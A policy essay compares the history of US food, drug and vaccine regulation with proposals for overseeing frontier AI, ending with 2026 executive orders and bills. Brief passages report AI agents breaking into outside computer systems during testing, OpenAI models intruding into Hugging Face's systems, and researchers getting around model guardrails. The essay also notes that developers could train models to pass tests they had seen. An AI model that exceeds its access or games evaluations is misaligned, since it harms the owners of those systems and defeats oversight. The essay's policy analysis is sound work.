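Harvey Wiley, the bureau's chief, drew many of these groups together. In the early 1900s he fed preservatives to volunteers from the department, who became known as the "poison squad", and he spoke regularly about adulterated food at women's clubs. State chemists also campaigned. Edwin Ladd of North Dakota, for example, warned that chalk dust, coal tar and toxic dyes in food were poisoning people (Prairie Public, 2025). Other state officials opposed a federal law, some because it might make them redundant and some because they suspected that Wiley was too close to certain manufacturers. Companies that sold nationally had reason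 to support a federal law because state food laws conflicted.

In the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran a series on patent medicines by the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams. He estimated that Americans would spend about $75 million on these medicines that year and would swallow large amounts of the alcohol and opiates in them. Wiley's bureau gave campaigners chemical analyses of the medicines, and women's groups sent Congress many petitions.

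### Two Senate votes

Law and Libecap tested which of these interests influenced senators by comparing a March 1903 vote on whether to take up a very similar bill with the February 1906 vote on the Act itself. The share of senators voting yes rose from 32% to 71%. For each vote, they estimated how features of a senator's state changed the chance of a yes vote, controlling for the senator's party and general ideology.

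| Feature of the state | Effect on a yes vote in 1903 | Effect on a yes vote in 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Produced straight whiskey | Higher | Higher |
| Produced blended whiskey | Lower | No clear effect |
| Larger patent medicine industry | Lower | No clear effect |
| More doctors per person | No clear effect | Higher, on weaker evidence |
| More dues paid to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union | No clear effect | Higher |
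| Had large food manufacturers | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Senators from the straight whiskey states were roughly 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes both times. Law and Libecap conclude that producers, reformers and officials all helped shape the law, and that journalism ended the stalemate by making it politically risky for senators to side with the patent medicine makers and blenders. The articles in *Collier's* fit that explanation better than *The Jungle*, because Sinclair's novel wasn't published as a book until the month of the second vote. The novel probably mattered more in the House, which acted in June.

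The table offers little support for Gabriel Kolko's view that the Act served large national food manufacturers. Senators from states with such companies may have been more likely to back it, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

The whiskey results rest on only six senators from the blending states and eight from the straight whiskey states. The change between the two votes is also less certain than it looks in the table. The estimates for temperance dues and patent medicines both moved as Law and Libecap expected, but the margins of error are so wide that, on a rough calculation, chance could explain either change. Law and Libecap also acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from a vote whether the press had informed the public or frightened it.

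### Two views of Wiley

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter treats Wiley as an institution builder in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). In Law's summary of the argument, the bureau earned a national reputation through its studies of adulterated food. Wiley then used that reputation to recruit allies as different as the temperance union, the National Consumers' League and the American Medical Association, until politicians came to support a law that most of the industry had opposed. On this view, an agency can gain some independence from companies and politicians if enough people trust its expertise.

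Coppin and High had given a much less flattering account two years earlier in *The Politics of Purity*. They argue that Wiley secretly allied himself with companies that stood to gain from regulation, and that he enforced the law to reward his supporters and punish his opponents. They also doubt that the public needed the law, arguing that adulterated food had caused no health crisis and that the only consumers demanding action were "a small number of middle class women".

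Law's reply to the second point is convincing. A buyer who pays for maple syrup and gets glucose loses money but doesn't fall ill, and most people don't campaign over a few cents a bottle. The charge of favouritism is harder to dismiss, because Law and Libecap accept that Wiley tried to enforce the Act in ways that helped straight whiskey distillers and food companies that used no preservatives.

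Wiley needed votes in Congress and had reason to accept help from anyone who offered it, so his alliances before 1906 prove little compared with his decisions in office.

### Ketchup and the Remsen board

In 1900 Americans could choose from over 100 brands of ketchup, according to the National Archives' *Contaminated Ketchup* (1909). Many factories made it from the skins and cores left over from canning tomatoes. The pulp travelled in barrels and often fermented on the way. Most manufacturers used the preservative sodium benzoate to stop the finished ketchup from spoiling.

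Wiley opposed benzoate based on his poison squad experiments. The Act did not mention benzoate, so the dispute was over whether a small dose was "deleterious". The dispute also divided the industry. H. J. Heinz had once used benzoate, as National Geographic's *How Henry Heinz Used Ketchup to Improve Food Safety* recounts, but had switched to ripe tomatoes and cleaner factories. Its ketchup cost more, and it spent heavily on advertising against its rivals' preservatives. One advertisement, quoted in *When Every Ketchup But One Went Extinct*, urged grocers to get rid of chemically preserved foods before the government confiscated them.

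A newspaper report of January 1908, *President's Hand in Pure Food Law*, describes how manufacturers of ketchup, preserves and syrup, along with California fruit growers, bypassed Wiley and appealed to the White House. The agriculture secretary, James Wilson, had already weakened Wiley in 1907 by giving decisions on enforcement policy to a new Board of Food and Drug Inspection. Roosevelt now wanted outside scientists to settle the disputed questions of safety.

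Roosevelt asked Ira Remsen, a chemist and the president of Johns Hopkins University, to lead a board of five. In *The United States Referee Board*, published in Scientific American in 1911, Remsen wrote that Roosevelt let him choose the other members, all professors of medicine or physiological chemistry, and promised them "the greatest independence". He also wrote that neither Roosevelt, his successor Taft nor Agriculture Secretary Wilson ever interfered. His account is not conclusive, because he was defending his own board against fierce public attacks. The board's main finding was that benzoate was safe in small quantities. According to *Playing Ketchup* (D'Mura, 2025), the FDA still classed small quantities as generally safe in January 2025.

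Companies lobbied the president, he bypassed the regulator, and the companies got the answer they wanted. If the scientists were right, their finding did not move policy away from the public interest, even though the process looked like capture. The bigger weakness was that Wilson chose the board's questions. He asked whether benzoate was harmful, but not whether it helped factories sell ketchup made from rotting tomatoes. Whoever writes the questions for an AI agency's scientific panel would have similar influence over its answers.

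Wiley assigned two of his analysts, Katherine and Arvill Bitting, to find out whether manufacturers could do without preservatives. The Bittings examined over 1,600 bottles and visited 20 ketchup factories. In January 1909 they published a method that used ripe tomatoes, more vinegar and longer cooking. Heinz and a few others already had recipes for preservative-free ketchup but had kept them private. D'Mura reports that most manufacturers then gave up benzoate, even though it remained legal, because customers had come to see it as a way of hiding bad ingredients.

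This episode is evidence against the idea that Wiley was working for Heinz. His bureau gave Heinz's competitors a free alternative to the company's secret method, which an official protecting Heinz would have had good reason not to do. Wiley also distrusted additives in general, not just those in ketchup. He may still have been wrong about benzoate, and Heinz certainly profited from his opinion.

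The bureau eventually found a better way to act against bad ketchup. One of its scientists, Burton Howard, developed a method of measuring mould, which the FDA's history calls indispensable for proving adulteration in court. A mould count measured rot directly, so it favoured no particular recipe. AI regulators will face a similar choice between requiring one safety technique, which would favour the developers who already use it, and testing the finished model, which would let developers choose their own methods.

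### A cancer cure in the Supreme Court

The Act's biggest legal defeat came in a case against a seller named Johnson, who had shipped tablets from Missouri with labels that presented them as a cancer treatment. The labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". Prosecutors charged him with misbranding, and he argued that the law did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure.

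In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed with Johnson. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that by misbranding, Congress had meant false statements about what a product was, such as its ingredients or place of origin. He pointed out that the Act's specific examples of misbranding were all of this kind. The Act also punished sellers who had made an honest mistake, which seemed fair for ingredients but harsh for "mistaken praise". Congress had also left misbranding to a bureau of chemists, who could analyse a tablet's contents but were an odd choice to judge its medical effects.

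The government had replied that exaggerated claims of cures were the main abuse in the patent medicine trade, and that Congress had rejected a substitute bill because it didn't cover them. Three justices dissented. Holmes's last argument is a warning for anyone drafting an AI law, because he used the agency's expertise as a reason to narrow its powers. If Congress gave an office of measurement experts authority over dangerous AI models, a court might conclude that Congress meant the office only to measure them.

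Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned claims of a cure that were "false and fraudulent". The word "fraudulent" meant that prosecutors had to prove a seller intended to deceive, so someone who sincerely believed in a worthless tonic could keep selling it. The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916), but according to the FDA's history, the bureau lost several cases against egregious products. An AI law that punished only knowingly false safety claims would have the same weakness, and would give developers a reason not to run tests that might disprove their claims.

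Even a successful prosecution cost the defendant little. The National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of "Mother Noble's Healing Syrup"* (1917) records a guilty plea and a $40 fine. Clark Stanley, who sold a "snake oil" that was mainly mineral oil, was fined $20 in 1916. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's AI industry to Stanley's trade and argues that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release. Stanley's fine supports the narrower point that small penalties after a sale won't deter a profitable business. If a false claim earns a company $5,000 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $200 fine, the expected penalty is $20. Seizure is even weaker against software, because officials can't recover every downloaded copy of a model the way they can impound a crate of bottles.

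### Help with quality

The agency had so little power to punish companies that it had to find other ways to change what they did. In *How do Regulators Regulate?*, Law (2006) studies its enforcement of the Act from 1907 to 1938 and argues that it succeeded only where it could offer companies something in return for complying, either a certificate of quality or technical help to improve their products. The evidence he examined is consistent with this argument.

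Food companies often wanted both advice and certification from the bureau. Officials showed manufacturers how to reduce spoilage, which saved them money and improved the reputation of canned food. The 1906 Act did not tell the bureau to give such advice. Congress later made one certification scheme official. From 1934, a seafood packer could ask for a federal inspector, pay fees that covered the cost, and mark food that met the law's requirements. Gulf coast shrimp carried a label saying that the FDA had supervised production, as Law describes in a history of food and drug regulation.

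Patent medicine makers had much less to gain. Technical advice could not make a false cancer cure work, and an accurate label would have ruined its sales. The trade therefore largely escaped the Act until Congress passed a stronger law in 1938, even though its abuses had done the most to win public support for the Act.

Law and Libecap note that the companies that gained from the agency's help were not the ones that had expected the Act to hurt their competitors. The bureau's later leaders were career officials without Wiley's commercial allies, and they put few restrictions on who could enter the market. The straight whiskey distillers had supported the winning side in Congress but did not gain lasting control of the agency.

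### When help for honest firms becomes capture

A certificate that raises a company's profits can also benefit its customers. Suppose a bottle of pure maple syrup costs 30 cents to make and is worth 50 cents to a buyer. A bottle diluted with glucose costs 10 cents and is worth 20, but buyers can't tell the two apart. If half the bottles are pure, a bottle is worth 35 cents on average. If bottles sell for that amount, an honest producer makes 5 cents and a cheat makes 25, so more producers cheat. Once only one bottle in five is pure, the average value falls to 26 cents, and honest producers can no longer cover their costs.

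A label that buyers can trust reverses this. Buyers will pay more than 30 cents for syrup they know is pure, so honest producers survive, buyers get the product they wanted, and only the cheats lose. Because the label moves policy towards the public interest, it is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, even if every honest producer lobbied for it.

By contrast, a company that sold margarine as margarine, to customers who knew what they were buying, still had to pay the margarine tax of two cents a pound. The tax therefore protected dairy farmers from honest competitors as well as dishonest ones. A useful way to tell whether a rule protects the public or an industry is to look at how it treats an honest seller of a cheaper product.

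The whiskey dispute fell between these cases. The 1906 Act let a company sell a mixture if the package said "compound", "imitation" or "blend", and it reserved "blend" for a mixture of "like substances". Labeling a whiskey as a blend gave buyers useful information, but making its producer call it an imitation could drive them away from a drink they liked. Wiley's efforts for the straight whiskey distillers are the strongest evidence of capture in the Act's early enforcement, but they depended heavily on Wiley himself, who resigned in 1912.

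A federal AI testing body without the power to compel developers could copy the shrimp inspectors by offering a government certificate of security. Hospitals and banks might pay more for a model that had one, which would give developers a reason to seek it. To keep the certificate from becoming a barrier, the testers would have to publish the standard and accept any developer that met it, including small ones with unfamiliar methods. A developer that expected to fail could still sell its model without the certificate.

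## Permission before sale: vaccine licences and drug approval

Unlike a voluntary certificate, a licensing law would stop a developer from selling anything until the regulator agreed. This gives officials more leverage than a fine does, because the company loses revenue for as long as they refuse. It could also protect incumbents better than any other rule, since rivals can't sell without permission. Congress first required federal permission to sell a medicine in 1902, for vaccines and similar products, and extended the idea to new drugs in 1938.

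### The deaths of 1901

Diphtheria, a throat infection, suffocated many children in the nineteenth century. From the mid-1890s doctors could treat it with antitoxin, a serum taken from horses that had received increasing doses of the toxin. City health departments and private companies both made the antitoxin.

In 1901 the St. Louis health department bottled diphtheria antitoxin from a horse with tetanus, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*. Staff skipped the usual test on guinea pigs, and thirteen children died. That autumn about 80 people in and around Camden, New Jersey, developed tetanus after smallpox vaccinations. Eleven died by one count, and nine according to *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020). Almost all the vaccine had come from H. K. Mulford, a Philadelphia company. Camden's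 health board blamed infection of the vaccination wounds, but a federal laboratory then found large numbers of bacteria in vaccines from various makers. Frightened parents elsewhere refused antitoxin for their children, and diphtheria deaths in Chicago rose by a third in November.

The Biologics Control Act of 1 July 1902 banned interstate sales of vaccines, serums and similar products made in plants without a federal licence. Each licence lasted a year, and the label had to show the licence number and the product's expiry date. The agency that became the Public Health Service inspected the plants and could suspend or revoke their licences.

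Parascandola, in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics*, credits the bill to the Medical Society of the District of Columbia, with help from the federal laboratory. The historian Jonathan Liebenau concluded that the large manufacturers were behind it. The evidence for his view is circumstantial but strong. After the deaths, doctors and officials debated whether governments should make the products themselves, which could have put the companies out of business. Massachusetts seemed close to producing its own smallpox vaccine. The bill passed in under three months without a hearing, a floor debate or a recorded vote, although the same Senate leaders held up the food and drug bill until 1906. A few weeks later Parke-Davis, a large Detroit manufacturer, told the health service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us".

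### How many producers survived

Inspectors visited ten plants in the first round. They recommended licences for six and refused four. Two of those four fixed their faults and passed a second inspection. Several other producers closed rather than submit to inspection. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)* puts the number of firms that went out of business at four. By 1903 the government had issued 13 licences, two of them to foreign producers.

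Over the longer run, the Act probably hastened a decline of small vaccine makers that was already under way. Esparza and colleagues list the 14 best-known "vaccine farms" of 1897 and the eight establishments licensed to make smallpox vaccine in 1912. Only two of the 14, in Marietta and Milwaukee, have clear successors among the eight. But a typical farm was a small stable with an operating room, and many had failed before any federal law existed. Parke-Davis and Mulford, which employed trained bacteriologists, had already entered the smallpox vaccine business in 1898.

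The large companies didn't get everything they wanted. New York City's health department got its own licence, and Massachusetts expanded its public production. Vaccines became much cleaner, and vaccination rarely left people with arms too sore for work, as it often had before.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a shift away from the public interest, which is hard to find here. Dirty vaccine farms competed with Parke-Davis and endangered children, so closing them served both the company and the public. The best evidence of harm is a 1904 complaint in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* about an "antitoxin trust" that had supposedly raised prices, but the complaint does not show that licensing was the cause.

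### What a licence certified

The Act let inspectors judge whether a plant was fit to make vaccines, but it did not require the product to work. Shortly before the first regulations took effect in 1903, a company applied to sell a "serum" of urea and mercury as a cure for blood poisoning. Health officials thought it was a quack remedy and feared that a federal licence number would help it sell. They refused, giving the weak reason that the company bought its ingredients from others. For years they interpreted the Act narrowly, leaving many doubtful products unlicensed so that the government would not appear to endorse them. Customers could similarly mistake a licence approving an AI developer's security for proof that its models gave accurate answers.

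Officials also added safeguards that the Act did not mention. They bought products on the open market and tested them. In 1905, at manufacturers' request, they issued a standard for measuring the strength of diphtheria antitoxin. From 1917 they asked the makers of three difficult serums to hold back each batch until the government had cleared it, and by 1932 this applied to every licensed product. The health service's lawyers decided in 1945 that it had no authority to require this. The service continued anyway, and in 1960 a more senior lawyer overruled the 1945 decision.

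The manufacturers had welcomed strict rules on cleanliness and accepted batch testing, but they fought a 1914 bill that would have written some of these powers into law. Their association feared that officials would use it to judge whether medicines worked and refuse those that didn't, though nothing in the bill concerned effectiveness. The association took more than two years to withdraw its objections, and the Senate never took up the bill.

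Licensing did not prevent another disaster. In 1955 the health service licensed several companies to make the new polio vaccine, and some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. Parascandola counts 71 cases of paralysis and 11 deaths, while Esparza and colleagues give at least 56 cases and five deaths. Cutter had held a biologics licence for decades, and the batches it released had passed the required tests. The inspectors could check a company's work only as well as the available tests allowed.

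### From poisoned medicine to drug approval

Ordinary drugs needed no federal permission until 1938. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent that the company had not tested for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Under the 1906 Act, officials could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained none.

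The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA an application with evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so a drug could go on sale because a reviewer was slow or overworked.

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already sold in other countries for morning sickness. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. Javorsky recounts that the American licensee made dozens of visits to press her, while the company and some of her own colleagues called her unreasonable. Kelsey kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, and each time the 60-day review period started again. In 1961 doctors in Europe began reporting severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children.

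The company needed permission only to sell thalidomide. While it waited, it gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and about 20,000 patients took it. Some American children were born with the defects it caused, even though Kelsey never approved its sale.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to use well-controlled studies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA explicitly approved it. The amendments also gave the agency control over human trials, required patients' consent and made companies report side effects.

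| Law | Who had to prove what | What happened if officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1902, vaccines and serums | The producer showed inspectors that its plant was fit to make them | The producer could not sell across state lines |
| 1906, food and drugs | The government proved in court that a product broke the law | Sales continued |
| 1938, new drugs | The company gave the FDA evidence of safety | The company could sell after 60 days |
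| 1962, new drugs | The company gave the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness | The company could not sell |

The difference shown in the last column affects how companies behave. Under the 1938 rule, an industry could benefit by keeping the agency short of staff. Under the 1962 rule, a staff shortage delayed the industry's own products, so companies had a reason to want a better-funded FDA. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI also set a time limit, although the review is voluntary. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the final order cut the government's time from 90 days to 30.

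Senator Estes Kefauver began his inquiry because of high drug prices, and his original bill would have weakened drug patents. The industry opposed the patent provisions, and Congress dropped them. If companies captured the 1962 law in any respect, it was more likely on prices than on the approval rule.

### Fewer drugs, and who lost them

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law came from Sam Peltzman in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old rules, then compared this with what happened. About 41 new drugs a year reached the market before the law and about 16 a year afterwards, whereas his model predicted almost no fall without it. Peltzman also found little sign that the law had removed many ineffective new drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent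 to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Part of the decline had other causes. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Between the early and late 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The British fall suggests that discoveries were becoming harder everywhere, but the steeper American fall suggests that regulation also played a large role there.

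Peltzman may also have undervalued proof of effectiveness. After 1962 the FDA reviewed roughly 3,400 products that had entered the market under the 1938 rules and eventually found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Many were combinations or variants of older drugs, so the result does not directly contradict his figures for new drugs, but it does show that patients had been paying for a lot of medicine that did not work.

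The number of new drugs has since recovered. The FDA approved 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*. But research costs have grown much faster. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, acknowledges that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Javorsky blames this partly on cautious officials, who face public anger if they approve a dangerous drug but seldom if they delay a good one.

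Small companies bore most of the burden. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of smaller drug companies. Large companies lost some productivity too, but they faced fewer new competitors and sold more of their existing drugs. For the largest companies, the extra sales outweighed the loss. Javorsky concedes that the cost of approval prices out many smaller companies and leaves them dependent on large ones for money or a buyer.

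A critic of licensing would expect Thomas's result, but it does not show that large companies controlled the FDA. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a regulator that learns about a product while it waits to decide and worries that approving a bad one would damage its reputation. Such a regulator may approve drugs from early entrants and established companies sooner, even if those companies do not control it.

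A simple example shows how experience can have this effect. Suppose an agency approves a drug once it is 90% sure that the drug is safe. Because of past dealings with an established company, it starts out 80% sure that the company's drug is safe, but it is only 50% sure about a newcomer's. Suppose a safe drug is four times as likely as a dangerous one to pass a trial. One successful trial raises the agency's confidence in the established company's drug to 94%, so the agency approves it. A successful trial of the newcomer's drug raises confidence only to 80%, so the newcomer must pay for a second trial.

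To test for favouritism, it is better to check whether a newcomer's reviews become faster as it builds up a good record than to look at waiting times alone. If they do not, the agency's caution would be harder to defend. An AI agency could easily produce the same pattern of longer waits for newcomers, because it would start with much more experience of the three or four largest developers than of anyone else.

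### Fees and deadlines

By the late 1980s, drug companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, were complaining about slow reviews. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency committed to deadlines. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years since, after negotiations between the FDA and the industry.

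The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that these negotiations are a weakness. The FDA has to account to companies for how it spends their fees and whether it meets its deadlines, and it holds more meetings with companies than with the public. The institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. In the FDA's own 2024 figures, fees covered about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs, close to that estimate, but a little under half of its whole budget.

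The fees sped up reviews, and the benefits were probably large. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at about 56,000 years at most, even if the 1992 law was responsible for all of it.

The deadlines may also have made approvals less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. However, few drugs were withdrawn, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the effect is real, reviewers may have rushed decisions on doubtful drugs.

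Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when it had more staff, whether taxes or company fees paid for them. Congress could therefore fund an AI agency from taxes, or set a fixed levy that developers paid to the Treasury and could not renegotiate. Under either arrangement, the agency would not regularly need developers' agreement to keep its staff.

Drug fees also show how to limit one burden on newcomers. The fee for an application with clinical data was more than $4 million in 2025, but a small company can have it waived for its first application. The waiver doesn't help with the much larger cost of the trials.

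### The case for an FDA for AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order that would let developers release new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order Trump signed in June did not require such proof.

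The AI Now study had examined the comparison two years earlier without endorsing or rejecting a new agency. It argued that a regulator has the most power just before a product reaches the market, when the company has the strongest incentive to comply. It also credited drug approval with producing knowledge, because companies had to find out how their drugs worked to sell them. *Certified Safe* (2024) went further and recommended that governments prepare to require approval for the most capable models.

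Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, rejects the analogy with drugs because he considers models closer to software or publishing. He notes that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first. He also argues that developers release models every few months, while federal reviews can take years, and that foreign developers would keep putting models online for anyone to download.

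How long a review takes depends on the tests, the staff and the deadline that Congress chooses, which weakens Castro's argument about speed. He cites the five to nine years that aviation officials take to review a new aircraft, but health officials cleared vaccines batch by batch for decades. His point about foreign models is harder to answer, because an American approval rule could keep a model out of American companies' products but could not stop a determined criminal from downloading it.

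He also warns that approval would become political, and that the government could hold up a company's models during an unrelated dispute. The Cato Institute (2026) likewise expects officials to punish companies they dislike. The export controls on Anthropic's models showed that this danger exists even without a licensing law. Another Cato Institute piece argues that even a vetting system set up by Congress would need to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Those protections would make it harder for officials to favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones.

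### What would count as the product, the test and the sale

Drug approval works partly because everyone can tell what the FDA has approved. A tablet has a fixed formula, and the company needs further permission for important changes. An AI developer can update a model every week, and its customers can train it further or connect it to new tools. A model that can only answer questions becomes more dangerous when someone gives it access to a company's computers. An approval law would have to state which changes required another review, covering enough of them to stop developers from getting a weak version approved and strengthening it later, but not so many that routine repairs had to wait.

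Deciding what to test is a bigger problem. The FDA and a drug company agree in advance on what a trial will measure, such as whether tumours shrink, and *Lessons from the FDA for AI* describes this as part of the agency's flexibility. The trial then tests whether one drug helps patients with one disease. A general-purpose model has no single use, and AI Now doubts that anyone could list its possible harms in advance. It thinks approval suits particular applications better. The FDA already approves particular applications in medicine, including more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*.

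Congress could have an agency test general models for a few named abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, rather than for overall safety. The agency would also check that the developer's safeguards stopped customers from using those abilities. Passing would not rule out other dangers, so the law would need to prevent developers from advertising it as a general guarantee. The agency would also have to keep some test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen.

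A drug also has a clear point of sale. AI Now adds that doctors and insurers act as a second check, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for an approved drug they think is useless. AI has fewer such checks, but some models would be easier to recall than pills. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off every customer within hours, but it can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to require stronger proof before a model is released for public download than before it is offered as a hosted service that the agency could suspend.

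Approval at the point of sale would still miss models that a developer uses only inside its own company. It would not have covered the agents that broke into outside computer systems in 2026, because they did so during testing. Thalidomide similarly reached 20,000 Americans through human trials, before Congress gave the FDA control over such trials in 1962. An AI law could likewise require developers to notify the regulator before giving a powerful new model access to the internet or to their own research systems.

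It would be difficult to decide which companies such a rule covered. AI Now points out that if developing a system for internal use is enough to count, then Walmart is an AI company. The rule could apply to what a model can do instead of what its owner sells, but the agency would need a way to find unannounced models.

The 1902 approach to vaccines may suit AI models used internally better than drug approval does, because it licensed the plant as well as controlling the product. An AI agency could inspect a developer's security and testing before the company had anything to sell, then check individual models as health officials checked batches of serum. But a company that failed the inspection would be shut out of the business, rather than delayed on one product. The two vaccine producers that failed in the first round and then passed knew which faults to correct. A small AI developer would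 need the same written reasons and a prompt second inspection. Otherwise the licence would protect its larger rivals, even if they had not asked for it.

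## What the current US proposals for AI oversight would create

No federal law requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, whereas drug companies must get permission to sell a new medicine. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward about ten bills, drafts and outlines for overseeing the most capable models, and the Trump administration was already reviewing some models before release. The proposals differ in who would lead the regulator, how that person would be chosen, what they could order, which developers the law would cover, who would pay, and what would happen to state laws.

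The idea of a licensing agency came partly from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that Congress did not pass, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the advanced chips and rented computing power that developers use to train them. The bill also stated that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", so its drafters were already worried about protecting incumbents.

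### Reviews under Executive Order 14409

The current system rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order also creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can voluntarily coordinate some of their cybersecurity work, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

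In a passage quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law instead, sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that particular exports need a licence, for its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had found ways around the models' safety guardrails. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

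The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. This fairly describes the pressure on developers. After watching Anthropic suspend its newest models, another company has good reason to wait for the government's approval, even though the order calls the review voluntary. But a licensing law would normally set a standard for developers to meet and let them appeal a refusal. The administration has not published its review framework, so developers have the burden of a licence without those protections.

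Five Democratic senators raised this problem in a letter of 4 August. According to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026), they objected to case-by-case regulation and to the secrecy of the standards for judging a model's risk. They gave the administration 30 days to explain how it decides to restrict a model's release, export or continued use (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They also argued that clear standards would help national security by giving companies more reason to build and buy American models.

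The reviews have since expanded. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. So developers face a growing list of requests from officials whose authority to insist on them is unclear. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these commitments match their statements to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

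This system has no single head, and existing agency budgets pay for it. State safety laws remain in force. The government's main testing body, CAISI, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Two of its prominent officials, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, had left by July 2026.

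### Giving the work to existing departments

Bills from several members of Congress would make voluntary AI review mandatory but leave enforcement to an existing department. The earliest of these bills still under discussion is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced in September 2025. It would assign testing to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons. The energy secretary, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, would run the programme on the department's budget.

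The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer could not release such a model without taking part in the testing. The bill has no clause displacing state laws.

The bill calls for participation in testing but sets no pass mark. Instead, the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The U.S. Senate text requires that plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, using the test results as evidence. Congress would know more about the dangers before it wrote detailed rules, but it would have to legislate twice, which could delay oversight. The ICC waited years for Congress to give it the power over rates that the courts had said it lacked.

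Stanford law professor Daniel Ho has cautioned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough" (Biometric Update), and has urged lawmakers to also require reports of harm after release. A year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after news that OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets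 DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system was capable of "catastrophic harm". The bill would give the department this emergency power but no routine inspections to warn it of a coming emergency.

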